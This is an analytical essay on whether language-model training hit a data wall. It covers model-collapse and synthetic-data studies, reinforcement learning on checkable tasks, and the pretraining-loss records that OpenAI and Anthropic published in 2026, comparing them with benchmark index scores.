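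Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the danger comes from discarding the old data. They trained sequences of models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, the loss rose from one generation to the next. When they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories, the loss stayed level or fell. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old data with a wholly synthetic set as large as the accumulated one, so dataset size alone does not explain the difference.

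They also proved a version of this for linear models. If new data replace old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, the error that generation i adds shrinks as 1/i², and the total can never exceed about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since nobody has to delete the web of 2022. But the result shows only that synthetic text need not do harm. (The "real" stories in the experiment were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

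In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic text helps by training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text, either by rephrasing web pages or by writing new textbook chapters. With large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text, and training on the synthetic textbooks alone was notably worse.

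Kang and colleagues see signs of model collapse in the textbook result. That reading is doubtful, since they trained only one generation of models, and a model trained on narrow textbook data could do badly on varied test material without any collapse. Their natural text was also unfiltered, so part of the benefit of rephrasing may have come from cleaning up bad pages.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, came closer to simulating a data wall. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of educational web text and trained models of four sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size with a single pass through the same text. The rewriter turned each document into a tutorial, a table, a list of questions and answers or a mathematical exposition. They counted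 the compute used for this rewriting toward the total budget.

Models trained only on the original text began to overfit after about three epochs, and further training made them worse at predicting new text. At every model size, the best mixture of originals and rewrites beat the best run on originals alone. The useful share of rewrites grew with the budget, from 13% to 71% for the largest model. But plain repetition was better for question answering at budgets of up to six epochs, and rewriting helped less when the originals came from a different web corpus.

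### Does synthetic text add information?

In Claude Shannon's theory of information, processing a text cannot increase what it reveals about the world, so a rewriter that has read only the original corpus cannot add facts to it. But Shannon's theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon and New York University, introduces a measure of how much structure a reader with limited computing power can learn from data. Processing the data can increase this amount. For example, an encrypted book and its plain version hold the same information for someone with the key and unlimited time, but a language model can learn only from the plain version.

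Roberts and colleagues' experiment with 5 billion tokens fits this account. The only outside text used to train their rewriters was 7 million tokens of instruction-following examples from a stronger model, so almost all of the gain must have come from making the same material easier to learn.

Synthetic text can also carry information from one collection of human writing to another. In a second set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues used rewrites from FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset described in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). SmolLM2, the model that wrote them, had been trained on specialised collections of mathematics and code. At 10²² operations, a model trained only on rewrites had about half the error on code of one trained only on natural text (0.53 against 1.04 bits per byte). The rewrites probably passed on what SmolLM2 had learned from its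 own training data. A developer who already holds all the available text cannot gain much this way.

But the rewriter's ability does not limit how good a model trained on its rewrites can become. A model whose training text was 32% rewrites predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2 did, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. Kang and colleagues also found that a generator with 70 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with 8 billion, which would be surprising if the benefit came mainly from the generator's own knowledge.

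Checking a model's answers can add new information to the training data in a way that rewriting existing text cannot. If a model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming and a program confirms the answer, the solution may be one that no person has written down. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. The commenter ESRogs suggested something close to this in 2022, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems relies on the same principle. It works less well for history or current affairs, where no program can tell whether a new sentence is true.

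## Did later models hit a data wall?

In November 2024, more than two years after the post, the press began to report something like a data wall. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, partly because good text was running short. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another laboratory, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he predicted that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". He reasoned, much as nostalgebraist had, that compute keeps growing but "we have but one internet".

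### The reception of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. It cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the model would not "crush benchmarks". Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API.

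GPT-4.5 scored better than its reception suggests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on it, compared with 128.8 for GPT-4o, which was nine months older. The best models without special training in reasoning were gaining about 6 points a year, so this 8.8-point gain was larger than the trend predicted. But Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash had reached 135.8 earlier that month, and OpenAI's own o1, a model trained to reason at length, had scored 142.7 in December. A much larger pretraining run still added some ability, but the gain was expensive compared with the alternatives.

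### Training sets after 2024

Developers of open-weight models often publish their token counts, so their demand for data can be measured directly. Villalobos and colleagues had found that training sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest disclosed sets grew at that pace for a while. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. A year later, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion, including images, for Llama 4 Scout.

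Growth in training data then nearly stopped. The trend implied about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026, but DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, released that month, on 33 trillion. It trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released later that year, on 45 trillion, again including images.

The counts levelled off at less than half of the roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens that Villalobos and colleagues' figures imply, even though they include repeated text and, for Qwen3, synthetic text. A shortage of good text could still explain this pattern, but developers may instead have found better uses for their compute. The number of tokens had also become a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout scores 130.5 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2, a larger model that Moonshot released three months later and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, scores 140.6.

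### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Much of the progress in those years came from a later stage of training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Developers give a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, including its intermediate steps. The program marks the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. People still have to supply the problems and checks, but they don't have to write out the solutions.

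Models trained this way also learn to write longer chains of reasoning before they answer. The extra tokens take more compute while the model is in use, but they let the developer make it more capable without enlarging it or finding more training text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

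Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Pairs of models with the same pretraining give a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1. A month later, DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made from the same base model by reinforcement learning, scored 139.7. Alibaba's two July 2025 versions of Qwen3-235B scored 139.0 without long reasoning and 144.8 with it. Each gain equals about a year of progress at the rate for models without reasoning.

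The wider acceleration is harder to attribute to one cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three of four measures, but notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, reinforcement learning has improved models most under the conditions developers trained them for, and may be a less general substitute for pretraining than the headline scores suggest.

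Reinforcement learning may also have given a one-time boost. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pretraining in scale, and that the speed-up would end once it had. In total, the speed-up would then bring the longer trend forward by less than a year. No such slowdown had appeared by the end of 2025. The best score rose from o3's 147.1 in April to GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1 in December, about 12 points a year.

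### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's models show how much ability can change while pretraining loss stays the same. The losses and Anthropic's scores below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 about figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published late in 2026. The table gives both Epoch AI's and Anthropic's scores because Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index.

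| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ in loss by only 0.002, but the gap between them is 22 points on Anthropic's scale and 18 on Epoch AI's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 should have been the best of the four models, judging by loss alone.

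The loss figures describe the base model before reinforcement learning begins, so they can't show whether that stage improved the models' predictions. The late-2024 reports often confused a plateau in pretraining loss with a plateau in ability.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI kept these losses private until 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that laboratories use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety limits. The losses cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and the test set is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, held out of training.

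According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. 机器之心 report that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month has a loss of 0.732. The number of options a model effectively chooses among at each token has therefore fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expected more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

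Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for the evaluation group METR. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speed-up as roughly four to ten times.

The improvement in the first line was uneven. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 over the next two years, up to o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and renewed improvement with GPT-5.3. So the plateau that people reported in 2024 was real at OpenAI. Yet Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's models rose from 126.2 to 153.3 between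 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

When the loss began to fall faster, ability kept rising at close to its existing rate instead of speeding up sevenfold. The index score rose by 7.8 points from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or about 13 points a year. The index has no natural unit, so equal steps on it may not represent equal gains in ability, but a given drop in loss clearly doesn't always correspond to the same rise in score.

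### How good is the measurement?

None of these numbers can go into the Chinchilla equation. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 is for general text, while GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is for code, which is more predictable. The two laboratories also divide text into tokens differently. The gap between the two numbers therefore doesn't measure how much better the newer model is.

Comparisons within OpenAI's record are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new way of splitting text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokens tend to be longer, which makes them harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This could make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small.

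The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact, and pointed out that recent models train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences in tokens. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which makes a large distortion from code less likely, although Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models or code.

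### Anthropic's curve

Data from a second laboratory, Anthropic, provide a better check. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's losses in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The values here are again from 机器之心.

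| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
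| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's models also went through a period of flat loss, during which three versions of Sonnet gained over ten points. The later acceleration is milder than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, then about twice as fast, at 0.043 a year, over the next seven months. Part of this speedup comes from including an unreleased model, because the earlier models are plotted by release date, some time after they were available inside the company. Anthropic's curve therefore supports the claim that pretraining is still improving, but only modestly supports a sharp break in 2026.

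### Why did the loss fall faster?

Steady growth in compute can't explain OpenAI's break. In the refitted Chinchilla equation, the avoidable loss of a compute-optimal model is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable loss shrinks by the same fraction each year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. For the fall to become seven times larger, compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A developer that had been increasing compute fourfold a year would have to increase it more than 16,000-fold a year.

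OpenAI's released base models had barely improved for two years, and the company may have chosen cheaper ones while it focused on reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that the first gigawatt data-centre campuses would arrive in 2026, including one for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Several years of growth in compute and improvements in method could then have reached OpenAI's models within a few months, producing a sudden jump. Anthropic's smoother curve fits this account, because a laboratory that had stalled less would have less to catch up on.

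GPT-4.5's results suggest that compute alone does not explain later models' lower loss. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, as Karpathy estimated, the increase should have removed a third of GPT-4's avoidable loss. The actual improvement was about 0.034, so GPT-4's avoidable loss would have been about 0.10 and the floor about 0.81. The best models of 2026 have losses well below that floor. Either the GPT-4.5 run went badly, or OpenAI has since changed its methods or data in a way that lowered the floor. This is only weak evidence, because the exponent comes from DeepMind's text and may not apply to OpenAI's code.

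According to 机器之心, Kaplan holds that better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that the compute used in a training run is now a much worse guide to ability than pretraining loss. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports, and some took far fewer. These figures exclude the compute Anthropic uses to run experiments and produce synthetic data, which Kaplan considers essential to the research.

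AI systems may have found some of those algorithms. The most detailed outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Pachocki expects the largest effect to come later, writing that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Better algorithms and delayed gains at OpenAI together seem the most likely explanation for what happened in 2026, but how much AI contributed is unknown.

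### Did the newer models use more human text?

We can't tell from the loss curves whether later models hit a data wall. Neither company's record shows how many tokens a model trained on, how often it repeated them, or how many were generated by other models. A lower loss could come from more text, better-chosen text, synthetic text or a better learning algorithm.

Anthropic's compute figure isn't enough to work out how much training data was used either. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, a little more than Llama 3 used. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 670 tokens per active parameter, the same run would use about 106 trillion, roughly the whole estimated stock of distinct usable text. Closed models may be anywhere in that range or outside it.

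Ivanov's data allow a rough estimate of how fast models would improve if text did run short and pretraining loss stopped falling. Among the 19 open-weight models, dating from January 2025 to July 2026, scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the best open-weight models were improving overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov was estimating the effect of a deliberate limit on loss, but a data wall would have much the same effect, cutting the pace of progress by about half. The estimate assumes that the pattern holds for closed models and that developers would not respond by putting more into reinforcement learning, though Kaplan expects they would under a limit.
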